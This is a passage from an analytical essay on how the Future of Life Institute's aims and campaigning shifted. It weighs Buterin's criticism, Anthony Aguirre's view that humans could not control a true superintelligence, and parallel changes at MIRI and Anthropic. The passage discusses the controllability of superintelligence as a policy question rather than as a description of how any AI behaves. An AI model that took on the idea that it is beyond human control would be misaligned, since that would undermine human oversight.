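Buterin is right that FLI's focus narrowed. Aguirre told Filan that FLI now works on nuclear and biological risks mainly where they involve AI. But Buterin overstates how new the political campaigning was. Before 2021 FLI had lobbied for the nuclear treaty, made a film against autonomous weapons that diplomats watched at the United Nations, and pressed the European Commission on AI. He also wants FLI to spend more on defensive technology, which he funds himself, so he isn't neutral. Former FLI staff don't seem to have published accounts supporting either side.

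Aguirre's views on control are the strongest evidence that at least one leader's aim has changed. In February 2025 he compared people trying to control superintelligence to ten kindergartners trying to control a chief executive, but told Filan that nobody knew whether the problem had a solution. By July he was more definite, telling Clearer Thinking that he believed people could no more control true superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors. The most he hoped for was that it would care about people's welfare, as parents care about their children's.

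Three months later FLI made scientific agreement on control a condition for lifting its ban. If Aguirre is right, no developer can ever meet that condition, and the ban he supports would be permanent in practice. He may have meant something more extreme by "true" superintelligence than FLI's definition requires, and he had written in March that humanity might one day choose to build systems less like tools. Other people at FLI may be more hopeful than he is. But FLI's 2017 principles were based on the assumption that somebody might build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, and its president now doubts that people could ever control it.

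### Explanations that the evidence can't separate

The effects of fast progress and failed cooperation on FLI's demands are hard to separate because the two happened together. FLI saw GPT-4 as both a surprising advance and the product of an out-of-control race, and wrote the pause letter in response to both. Separating the effects would require a period in which AI advanced quickly while the companies restrained themselves.

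Events in the autumn of 2026 came closest to testing whether the companies' refusal to cooperate was the main reason for Aguirre's demands. If it was, he might have softened them when leaders of several companies called for a slower pace, but he kept them. However, the companies offered only voluntary measures that fell well short of a pause, so he could reasonably have decided that little had changed.

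The main cause was probably outside FLI, because MIRI and Amodei changed course too. MIRI announced a turn towards policy in January 2024, although it had different leaders and a much smaller gift from Buterin. Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023 but argued for one in 2026, even though his company had strong commercial reasons to oppose it. FLI's money and staff can't explain these changes, so the most likely cause is the progress of AI, which all three saw. FLI's campaigning may have influenced MIRI and Amodei, but both had followed AI closely for years and could judge that progress for themselves.

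The influence of money at FLI is almost impossible to separate from that of its staff. The gift paid for the policy team and the advertising. The founders may have planned a large campaign because they suddenly had the money, or they may have used the money for a campaign they already wanted. The two-year delay before the letter is slight evidence for the second possibility. The board's minutes from 2021 to 2023 might settle the question if FLI published them.
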